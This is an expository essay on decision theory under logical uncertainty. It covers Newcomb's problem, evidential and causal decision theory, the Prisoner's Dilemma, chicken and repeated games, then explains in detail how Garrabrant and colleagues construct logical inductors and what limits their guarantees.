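# Decision theory under logical uncertainty: logical inductors and the claim that one-shot games are repeated games

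## Logical uncertainty and the test problems of decision theory

An agent is logically uncertain about a statement when the statement's truth or falsity follows from what the agent already knows, but the agent has not yet worked it out. Mathematicians are logically uncertain about unproved conjectures, and programmers about the output of a program that is still running. Decision theory, the study of which choices are rational given an agent's beliefs and aims, has mostly ignored this kind of uncertainty. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the usual idealised agent to a video-game player who can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any button. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world, cannot model the whole world in this way.

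The logical inductor, introduced in 2016, is a precise account of how a reasoner might assign probabilities to unproved statements, and several theories of choice build on it. One claim from this work is that a game played only once may in effect be a repeated game if the players can study or simulate other instances of the decision they face. Judging that claim requires understanding why ordinary probability does not allow for logical uncertainty and knowing the few standard problems on which theories of choice disagree.

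### An unseen coin and an uncomputed digit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program it runs can still be unsure what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which they have not worked out. They can settle the question about the digit by thinking, without observing anything, but no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed.

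Most people would say 50% in both cases, but the laws of probability allow that answer only for the coin. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, because B is true whenever A is. Suppose the digit is odd. That follows by arithmetic from the definition of pi, with no further premises, so it also follows from "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be just as certain that the digit is odd. If the digit is even, the same argument shows that the probability of "odd" must be 0. So 50% is wrong either way, and every theorem must get probability 1, however long its shortest proof is. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

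The classic defence of the laws of probability has the same problem. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the reasoner's own odds, that together lose money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that beliefs ought to obey the laws of probability. But if someone will buy or sell a one-dollar bet on "odd" for 50 cents, a bookie who has computed the digit can take the winning side. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells (1990) with observing that a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks to exploit the reasoner. Read strictly, then, the demand not to be exploitable requires the reasoner to know all of mathematics already.

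A reasoner who is not logically omniscient always has another theorem to prove, and it may bear on questions that are still open. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which his result does not settle. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine how much to raise it, because a perfect Bayesian would have assigned the conjecture a probability of 0 or 1 from the start, if the axioms decide it. Such a reasoner needs a sequence of probability assignments, one for each stage of thinking, that improves as the thinking continues.

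Getting everything right eventually is too weak a standard for such a sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two claims about a program run on the input 7, one that it outputs 0 and the other that it outputs 1. A reasoner could give both claims 100% probability until the program halts, then correct the error, and still be right in the limit. A sensible reasoner notices early on that the claims can't both be true and keeps their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. Similarly, a reasoner with no shortcut for computing distant digits of pi should give about 10% probability to the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7.

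### How far out of reach the omniscient probabilities are

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that nobody can skip the sequence and compute the omniscient probabilities directly. They start with Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework for probabilities over the sentences of arithmetic, in which every arithmetical truth has probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add.

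Suppose that some formula of arithmetic defined such a probability function, which is a much weaker condition than computability. Then arithmetic could also express the property of having probability 1. Among sentences of pure arithmetic, exactly the true ones would have this property, because a false sentence has a true negation and so gets probability 0. But Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the arithmetical truths. So no formula defines the probability function, and it is therefore not computable either. Gaifman and Snir knew of this difficulty and proposed requiring definability only for simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues reasonably find this unsatisfying, since the point of adding arithmetic to the language was to assign probabilities to the richer sentences too.

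The most natural weakening is to replace truth with provability, so that only theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, must have probability 1. One way to assign such probabilities is to go through a list of all sentences, accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case its negation is accepted. Accepted sentences get 1 and the others get 0, and a weighted average over several such lists gives values in between. The resulting probabilities are definable in arithmetic, but they are computable only in the limit. For any sentence, a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right value, but no one can tell at any stage how far off the current guess is, or in which direction.

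No computable probability function of this kind can exist. If one did, a program could use it to go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one, accepting either the sentence or its negation so that everything accepted so far has a probability above zero. The program would produce a complete and consistent set of answers to every question of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

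These results concern the finished probabilities, so they allow a method whose probabilities are computable at every stage and fully coherent only in the limit. Logical inductors are such a method. But Mercier and colleagues also object that convergence without a known rate is of no use to finite beings, and this objection does apply to logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm impractical and its convergence bounds poor.

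According to Garrabrant and colleagues, earlier attempts mostly tried to loosen the rules of coherence. I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. Gaifman worked out in 1964 what full coherence means for probabilities over logical sentences. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the inequality between A and B should apply only once someone has proved the implication, which leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and co-authors defined a distribution over sentences, designed so that a reasoner would avoid extreme confidence without proof and would approach certainty in a true generalisation as it saw more instances. Will Sawin and Abram Demski then showed that the distribution has no computable approximation, and that no computable method can meet both conditions along with even a weak form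 of coherence. Logical inductors therefore give up the requirement to approach certainty in true generalisations.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theories differ on actions that correlate with good outcomes without causing them. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

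| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. The expected utility of an action A is the sum of P(S | A) × U(A and S) over all possible states of the world S. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

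Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by what it causes. In David Lewis's version, the agent considers hypotheses K about how the outcome depends causally on the action A, and weights them by P(K) instead of P(K | A). The predictor has already acted, so the agent's choice can't change what is in the boxes. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth p × 1,000,000 dollars, and taking both is worth exactly 1,000 dollars more. This holds for every p, so taking both boxes dominates, meaning that it is better whether the opaque box is full or empty.

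According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that each one-boxer who got rich passed up another $1,000. They can even move much of the dispute from the act to the rule behind it, by granting that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor comes along while insisting that acting on the disposition is a mistake.

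EDT also has embarrassing cases, such as Evidential Blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein describe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). An investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. An honest researcher who can predict the investor perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real, and sends a letter asking for 100 million only if there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor will refuse. The letter explains all this. Once the investor has the letter, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal and the loss is 100 million, while refusing would be evidence that there is one and the loss is 150 million. An investor who follows EDT therefore pays, although the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal. This investor gets the letter 99.6% of the time and loses about 100.2 million on average,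 while one who refuses loses 0.6 million on average.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, and twins who play it

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the row player's listed first, the game looks like this:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

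A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch and get 5 instead of 3. Nor is one player cooperating while the other defects, because the cooperator could switch and get 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches gets 0 instead of 1. Randomising adds no other equilibrium. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating gets 3p on average and defecting gets 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is p + 1 more for any p. So mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer the 3 each they would get from mutual cooperation.

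Suppose that the players are twins who think alike and know it. Under EDT each compares 3 for cooperating (since the twin will too) with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. This holds even if the twins are not perfectly alike. If their choices match with probability q, whichever choice one makes, the expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and 5 − 4q for defecting, so cooperation is better when q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Under CDT the agent treats the twin's choice as a fact it does not influence, so the calculation above favours defection. Soares and Fallenstein object that this calculation varies one twin's action while holding the other's fixed, which is impossible for two identical deterministic programs, whose actions are connected logically but not causally.

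An example in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2013) shows why that connection involves logical uncertainty. Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers, who have never been in contact, each build a calculating machine and set it to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. An onlooker who knows that both machines work, but has not done the multiplication, assigns a 50% probability to the third digit of the product being even. If the Chinese machine then shows an odd third digit, the onlooker can be sure that the Mayan one will too. The outputs are linked because both depend on the same mathematical fact, which the onlooker did not know. Neither machine affects the other, and full knowledge of their physical construction would not explain the link. An agent deliberating about a twin is in a similar position, except that the calculation it has not finished is its own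 decision.

### Chicken and correlated equilibrium

In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each may swerve or keep going. Here is a version with common textbook payoffs:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. So there are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of about 4.67. Committing first is an advantage, because a driver who visibly cannot turn the wheel leaves the other to choose between swerving for a payoff of 2 and going straight for a payoff of 0.

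The drivers can do better in a correlated equilibrium, where a device draws an outcome at random and privately tells each player what to do, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. Suppose the device picks with equal chances among "both swerve", "only the first driver swerves" and "only the second driver swerves". A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 and swerving would give 6. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, and so expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. Before the draw, each driver expects 5, more than in the equilibrium where both randomise independently.

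No such device helps in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Any player told to cooperate does better by defecting, whatever the signal implies about the other's move, so the only correlated equilibrium is again mutual defection.

### What repetition changes

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of the Prisoner's Dilemma type 100 times in a row. The players sometimes cooperated, although in equilibrium they would defect in every round. The argument for this equilibrium, known as backward induction, starts with the last round. No rounds follow round 100, so the players treat it as a single Prisoner's Dilemma and both defect. In round 99 they know that they will each get 1 in round 100 whatever they do now, so threats and promises about round 100 cannot influence them, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier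 round, back to round 1. With the payoffs above, each player gets 100 over the whole game, compared with 300 if both always cooperated.

The argument depends heavily on what the players believe about each other. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* contains the standard objections to it. One is that a slight chance that the other player will not always defect can make it rational to cooperate for a long time. Another is that the players must keep expecting rational defection from each other in the next round even after, say, fifty rounds of cooperation. However, the players can reason backwards without knowing exactly when the game will end, if it is common knowledge that it cannot outlast some number of rounds.

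The induction cannot start without a known last round. Game theorists usually model this with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so that a payoff n rounds ahead is multiplied by δⁿ. One can equally read δ as the chance, after each round, that there will be another. John Nash made this point in written comments on a draft of Flood's report, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025). In the same few sentences he described the strategy now called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects.

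Two grim-trigger players who cooperate throughout get 3 / (1 − δ) each. A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, totaling 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more, so grim trigger is then a best reply to itself.

Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Against it, a player can defect once for 5, get 0 in the next round as punishment, and then return to mutual cooperation. Deterring this requires 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ of at least 2/3. But when δ is above 2/3, tit-for-tat, unlike grim trigger, makes a threat that a rational player would not carry out. After one stray defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting on each other, and the one whose turn it is to retaliate would do better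 to cooperate. Game theorists call strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium only if they remain best replies from every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to see.

Repetition can sustain many outcomes besides cooperation. The folk theorem states that when players care enough about future rounds, a repeated game has equilibria for almost every outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others can force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, since a player can always defect and the worst the other can do is defect as well. The players can therefore average 3 each by always cooperating, or 2.5 each by taking turns exploiting each other. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and so is an arrangement in which one player always cooperates while the other defects every second round, which gives them averages of 1.5 and 4. The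 exploited player accepts this because refusing would lead to permanent mutual defection, at 1 a round.

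## How a logical inductor sets its probabilities

Garrabrant and colleagues require that no bettor with a reasonably fast strategy be able to win an unlimited amount from their reasoner while risking only a limited sum. The reasoner may still lose many bets, since only an omniscient reasoner could be sure of never losing to a better-informed bookie.

Logical inductors treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 30% must be willing to buy or sell shares in it for 30 cents each. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, introduces the idea through programs that look for a proof within a fixed computing budget. Such a search either finds a proof or doesn't, whereas a price can express any degree of confidence in between.

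### Prices, proofs and worlds

A pricing is a computable function that gives every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a rational number from 0 to 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each step in the sequence is called a day, and Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n.

The market is like a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The reasoner fills in the prices one column at a time. This layout separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out.

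The deductive process supplies the reasoner with proofs. It can be any computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, in which each set contains the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that the process could instead supply bits of a webcam image, and the same method would then learn to predict the webcam.

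To value a trader's shares on day n, the definition must specify which sentences might still turn out to be true, and it does this with a crude test called propositional consistency. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all the sentences of the language. It is propositionally consistent if it respects the connectives, so that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true, "not A" is true exactly when A is false, and so on. A simple equation, or a sentence that begins with "for every x" or "there is an x", counts as a single unit with no inner structure. If the definition allowed only logically possible worlds, a share in "the digit is odd" would be worth exactly 1 or exactly 0 from the first day, and finding out which would mean settling the question the reasoner is supposed to be unsure about.

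A world in which the digit is both odd and not odd fails this test, but one in which it is both odd and even passes until the deductive process has listed enough theorems to connect "odd" with "not even". The plausible worlds on day n are the propositionally consistent ones in which every sentence of Dₙ is true. A program can find the plausible combinations of truth values for any finite collection of sentences by going through a truth table.

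A simpler market would pay out on a share only when the deductive process produced the sentence. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that prices in that market would track whether a sentence is provable. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, shares in it and in its negation would never pay, so both should cost nothing. Valuing shares by plausible worlds lets such sentences keep prices above 0, and lets the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, as probabilities should.

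### Traders, and why their orders must be continuous

A trading strategy for day n is an order to buy or sell shares in finitely many sentences. Suppose a trader buys 4 shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells 3 in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sells 1 in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. The trader pays a net 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47 dollars. An order for x shares at price p gains x(1 − p) in a world where the sentence is true and loses xp in a world where it is false, with x negative for a sale. Every order has an expected gain of zero under the market's probabilities that day, so a trader can expect to profit only if those probabilities are wrong.

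The amounts in an order can depend on prices, including those of the same day. The trader writes each amount as a formula that combines prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing by quantities that cannot fall below 1. One such formula is max(0, a − b), where a is the price of φ on day 6 and b is the price of ψ on day 7. If those prices are 0.50 and 0.20, the order is for 0.30 of a share. The order for one sentence can depend on the prices of any others. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* describes this as a quirk of the framework, since one might have left the market to work out such connections.

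A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program writes out the strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. This limit applies only to writing down the strategy's formulas. Evaluating them requires the day's prices, which may take much longer to compute. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the short version of their work, that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. The same method would work with linear-time traders, but the resulting inductor would recognise fewer patterns.

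All the permitted formulas are continuous, so a small enough change in prices makes only a small change in the order. Continuity matters because prices and orders will depend on each other. Since the market is computable, the language of arithmetic can express sentences about its prices, including a sentence χ that amounts to "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and buyers profit; otherwise, χ is false and sellers profit. Without the continuity requirement, a trader could buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any other price, so it would trade at every price and always profit.

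A continuous trader cannot jump from buying to selling as the price changes. If it buys one share at 49 cents and sells one at 51, there must be a price in between at which it does not trade. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret this restriction as the trader seeing prices only to finite precision. They think something like it is unavoidable if a market is to have accurate beliefs about itself, though they mention other ways to achieve the effect. For instance, traders might see random "true" or "false" verdicts, drawn with the market's probabilities, instead of prices.

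### The criterion

To assess a trader on day n, add up all its orders so far, including the cash it has paid and received, and work out what the total is worth in each world that is plausible on that day. Then collect these values for all days and all plausible worlds:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A logical inductor is a market that satisfies the criterion.

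If a market always prices both a sentence and its negation at 0.60, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of 1.20. Exactly one of the two is true in every propositionally consistent world, so the trader owes 1 and keeps 0.20. It can repeat this every day, gaining 0.20 × n after n days without its net worth ever falling below zero in any such world, so the market is not a logical inductor. The trader needs no proofs and no opinion about the sentence. A more careful version would sell max(0, p + q − 1) shares of each, where p and q are the two prices. Here it would sell 0.20 of a share of each and gain 0.04 a day, and it would stop selling once the prices fell to a sum of 1.

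A trader needs more patience to profit from patterns among theorems. Suppose that a program can quickly write down one sentence for each day, that every sentence is a theorem with a long proof, and that the market always prices the day's sentence at 0.30. Every share will eventually gain 0.70, but until its sentence is proved, there may be plausible worlds in which the sentence is false and the share is worthless. Say the nth theorem is proved on day 10n. A trader who buys one share a day has spent 300 dollars by day 1,000 but holds only 100 shares in proved theorems, so in the worst plausible world it is down 200 dollars. By day 10,000 it is down 2,000. Its possible losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the market, even though every purchase eventually makes a profit.

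Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that buys one share and waits for the proof before buying another. In this example it buys on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. It never has more than 30 cents at stake, and by day 1,000 it has made three profits of 70 cents each. The gains come more and more slowly, but they have no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market. It can tell when a proof has arrived by running the deductive process itself, a few days behind if necessary.

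Requiring a lower bound also excludes traders that win by raising the stakes. For example, a trader might buy 10 shares of a sentence when the price is low and sell them when it rises, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It profits on every batch, but before each sale it stands to lose more than ever before, so its plausible net worth has no lower bound.

A trader can also exploit a market by buying shares that never pay out. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents each and 10 of B at 30 cents each, for a total of 5 dollars. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars together. The trader can repeat the purchase for as long as those prices persist.

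### Setting prices against one trader

It is not obvious that logical inductors exist, because there are infinitely many efficient traders and the market has to prevent all of them from exploiting it. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an inductor from three procedures. The first is a market maker, which sets prices to counter a single trader, given that trader's strategy for the day.

Say the trader's order concerns k sentences. A set of prices for them is a point in a k-dimensional cube, with one coordinate from 0 to 1 for each sentence. Consider the following adjustment. To the price of each sentence, add the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices (or subtract the number it would sell), and if the result is above 1 or below 0, set it to 1 or 0:

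new price of φ = max(0, min(1, price of φ + shares of φ ordered))

Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the formula guarantees that there are prices at which the trader cannot make money. Orders vary continuously with prices, so the adjustment is a continuous map from the cube to itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged. If the trader is buying φ at such a point, the price of φ must already be 1, since otherwise the adjustment would raise it. If the trader is selling φ, the price must already be 0. The trader therefore buys only at 1 dollar and sells only for nothing, so it cannot make money in any world.

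In the simplest case, the trader buys 0.40 − p shares of φ when the price is p, so it sells when p is above 0.40. The adjusted price is p + 0.40 − p = 0.40, so the fixed point is 0.40, where the trader makes no trade. A trader that buys one share at any price forces the price to 1.

The first of these traders can be combined with one that follows the earlier arbitrage strategy. At prices p for φ and q for "not φ", the second trader sells p + q − 1 shares of each, or buys if that number is negative. The total order for "not φ" is zero only if p + q = 1, and then the total order for φ is zero only if p = 0.40. So the market maker has to price φ at 0.40 and "not φ" at 0.60. Neither trader alone would fix both prices, because the first never trades "not φ" and the second's orders depend only on p + q.

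Garrabrant and colleagues consider this division of labour one of the main differences between their method and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which predicts a sequence of observations by a weighted vote among all computable hypotheses. Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to make its own predictions about the data, whereas a trader sees the combined prices and only has to find one thing wrong with them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as an extension of 2012 work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who used a betting market to predict events.

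Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how to find the fixed point, whose coordinates may be irrational. The market maker therefore searches through finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which day n's order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Such a list exists because rational prices close enough to the fixed point meet this condition. The market maker can test each list because only the k sentences in the order matter, and they have at most 2ᵏ combinations of truth values. Over all days, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in any world. Sentences outside the order get the price 0, so on any day all but finitely many sentences have probability 0.

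The market maker does not use the list of proved sentences. Its guarantee covers inconsistent worlds as well as consistent ones, so, as Fletcher (2017) notes in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, the trader fails to exploit the market relative to any deductive process. Proofs can therefore influence prices only through the traders' orders and budgets.

### Budgets and the trading firm

The remaining task is to merge all efficient traders into one, so that a market maker that keeps the merged trader from exploiting the market also keeps each individual trader from doing so. Simply adding their trades together won't work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel out the gains of another that had found a real flaw in the prices.

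The second procedure, the budgeter, solves this by limiting a trader's losses to b dollars. It first checks whether the trader's past orders would have brought its net worth to −b or lower in some world that was plausible at the time. If so, it cancels all further orders. Otherwise it compares what the trader would lose today in each plausible world with what it has left there, and shrinks the whole order just enough that the trader can cover its losses in all of them. Suppose the budget is 1 dollar, the trader is already down 70 cents in the worst plausible world, and today's order would lose another 60 cents there. Only 30 cents remain, so the budgeter halves the order.

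The budgeter doesn't change the trades of a trader that never comes near its limit. By definition, any trader that exploits the market has a lower bound on its net worth, so its trades are unchanged if b is large enough. The deductive process also enters the calculation at this step. A proof rules out the worlds in which shares in the proved sentence were worthless, so a trader that bought them early has more to spend. A trader that sold too many has used up its budget and stops trading.

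The third procedure, the trading firm, combines all efficient traders into one. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the firm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each program it has reached for at most the number of steps given by the paired polynomial at n. If the program doesn't output a valid strategy in time, the firm records no trade for that pair that day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and nothing else.

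Starting on day k, the firm runs infinitely many copies of trader k, one for each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies each copy's orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. On any given day, all sufficiently large budgets leave the trader's orders unchanged, so the firm can add up the weights of those copies and compute its total order in finitely many steps. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars before its orders are scaled down, so the firm can lose at most the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which is 2 dollars.

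### Why no efficient trader exploits the result

On each day of the algorithm, the firm computes its combined strategy from all earlier prices, and the market maker then sets prices at which that strategy gains almost nothing. These prices are the inductor's probabilities for that day.

Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. It appears on the firm's list under some number k, and for some budget b the budgeter never interferes with it. In every plausible world, the firm's net worth is then at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ times that trader's, minus 2 dollars to cover any losses by the others. Because k and b are fixed and the trader's net worth has no upper limit, the firm's has none either. But the market maker keeps the firm's total gain below 1 dollar in every world, which is a contradiction, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

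The same two bounds limit how much a trader can win. Since 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ times its net worth, minus 2, must stay below 1, its net worth must stay below 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of 3 dollars, the limit is 24,576 dollars. If the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, a program of 100 bits comes after about 10³⁰ others. It doesn't start trading until about day 10³⁰, and the limit on its winnings has some 10²⁹ digits. A few promising strategies could be moved to the head of the list, but for nearly all strategies the guarantee has no practical effect within any realistic time.

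### What the computation costs

Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions to make the proofs clear and call the algorithm's running time "abysmal". They give no formula for it, because it depends on the order in which the firm lists traders and the market maker tries out prices. The algorithm is slow because the market maker tests one candidate list of prices after another, each against a number of truth assignments that can double with every additional sentence, and the firm trades in more sentences as it takes on traders. Oscar Cunningham, in a comment on Yuan's blog post about the work, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), calls the firm a "super-bookie" and observes that it is computable but not efficiently computable. The inductor therefore needs much more than polynomial time to withstand polynomial-time traders.

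A faster algorithm might do better, and Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long each day's prices take to compute and how many days they need to settle. But the halting problem rules out any computable bound on how long the prices of theorems take to approach 1. Suppose some logical inductor had such a bound, a computable function f such that the price of any theorem φ stays above 1 − ε after day f(φ, ε). We could then decide whether any given sentence φ is provable by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other tries ever smaller values of ε and ever later days, looking for a day after f(φ, ε) on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or lower. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles somewhere below 1, by one of the results that follow from the criterion, so the second search succeeds.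 Since no program can decide provability in a theory that is able to describe computations, f cannot exist.

Mercier and colleagues complain that convergence comes without a known rate. The problem goes further, because for every logical inductor, not just this algorithm, any function that bounds the waiting time for all theorems is uncomputable. Someone watching the price of a conjecture hover around 0.80 therefore cannot in general calculate how long to wait before concluding that it will never reach 1.

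The algorithm also offers little insight into why a particular price changes. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the way it updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and they leave room for a more principled account of how a single proof should change the probabilities of related sentences. They suggest that a practical version might work in a narrow domain, using only constant-time and linear-time traders and finding approximately stable prices by a standard numerical method such as gradient descent. In the 2016 paper, they leave this as a future experiment.

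### How the criterion weakens the Dutch book argument

Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 both called for a weaker version of the Dutch book argument, in the hope that a reasoner who was hard to exploit would also reason well. Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that any account of logical uncertainty would have to draw on complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The logical induction criterion combines these suggestions. As Yuan describes it, an efficient bookie cannot make arbitrarily large amounts of money from a logical inductor unless it is willing to take arbitrarily large risks.

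A bookie who knows the 87,653rd digit of pi cannot exploit a logical inductor, because only unlimited winnings count as exploitation. The bookie can win only until the price of the sentence about that digit settles at its truth value. The limit on computing time does not exclude this bookie, since a program with the digit written into it runs quickly. A logical inductor may lose any finite amount to any number of traders, whereas under the classical argument a single sure loss of one cent is enough to show that a reasoner is irrational.

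The time limit matters when a bookie has an endless supply of such facts. For example, a bookie might bet on day n on the digit of pi in position 2ⁿ. If it could compute these digits in time, it would keep winning forever against a reasoner who gave each possible value 10%. No known method can do this in a number of steps polynomial in n, so the criterion probably does not require the reasoner to know the digits. The continuity condition restricts the bookie further, since it cannot respond to arbitrarily fine differences in price. The bookie's gains are also judged by worlds that fit the proofs so far, which may include impossible worlds.

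The new standard is stricter in one respect, though. A Dutch book has to lose the reasoner money whatever happens, while exploitation only requires that the trader's possible gains be unlimited and its possible losses limited. For example, a market's price might sink towards 0 for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A trader can buy one share when the price falls to 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8 and so on, and never spend more than 1 dollar altogether. There are always plausible worlds in which the sentence is true and every share is worth a dollar, so the trader's possible gains have no limit and it exploits the market. But there are always others in which the sentence is false and the trader loses what it spent, so this is not a Dutch book.

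The weakened argument seems to have less force than the original as an account of rational belief for a reasoner with a finite life. One could overwrite an inductor's prices with nonsense on any finite number of days and it would still satisfy the criterion, because each trader can gain only a finite amount from the change. The record of a reasoner who lived for a million days would therefore be compatible with either satisfying or violating the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues rest much of their case on other grounds. They designed the criterion to secure only two of the conditions that earlier writers had placed on good reasoning under logical uncertainty, namely that the method be computable and that no one can run a Dutch book against it in practice. They then proved that versions of ten more conditions follow from the criterion.

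## What logical inductors learn, and what the theorems leave out

Nearly all the proofs of these further conditions follow the same pattern. They start by assuming that a market's prices lack some good property, then describe a trader who could profit from this forever at limited risk, and conclude that every logical inductor has the property. The traders below are rough versions that switch abruptly between buying and selling. In their full proofs, Garrabrant and colleagues replace these switches with gradual changes to meet the continuity requirement.

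### Prices settle, and the settled prices are coherent

The price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could buy one share at 0.40, sell it at 0.60 and start again. The trader would earn 20 cents per swing and never have more than 40 cents at stake, so endless swings would bring unlimited profit.

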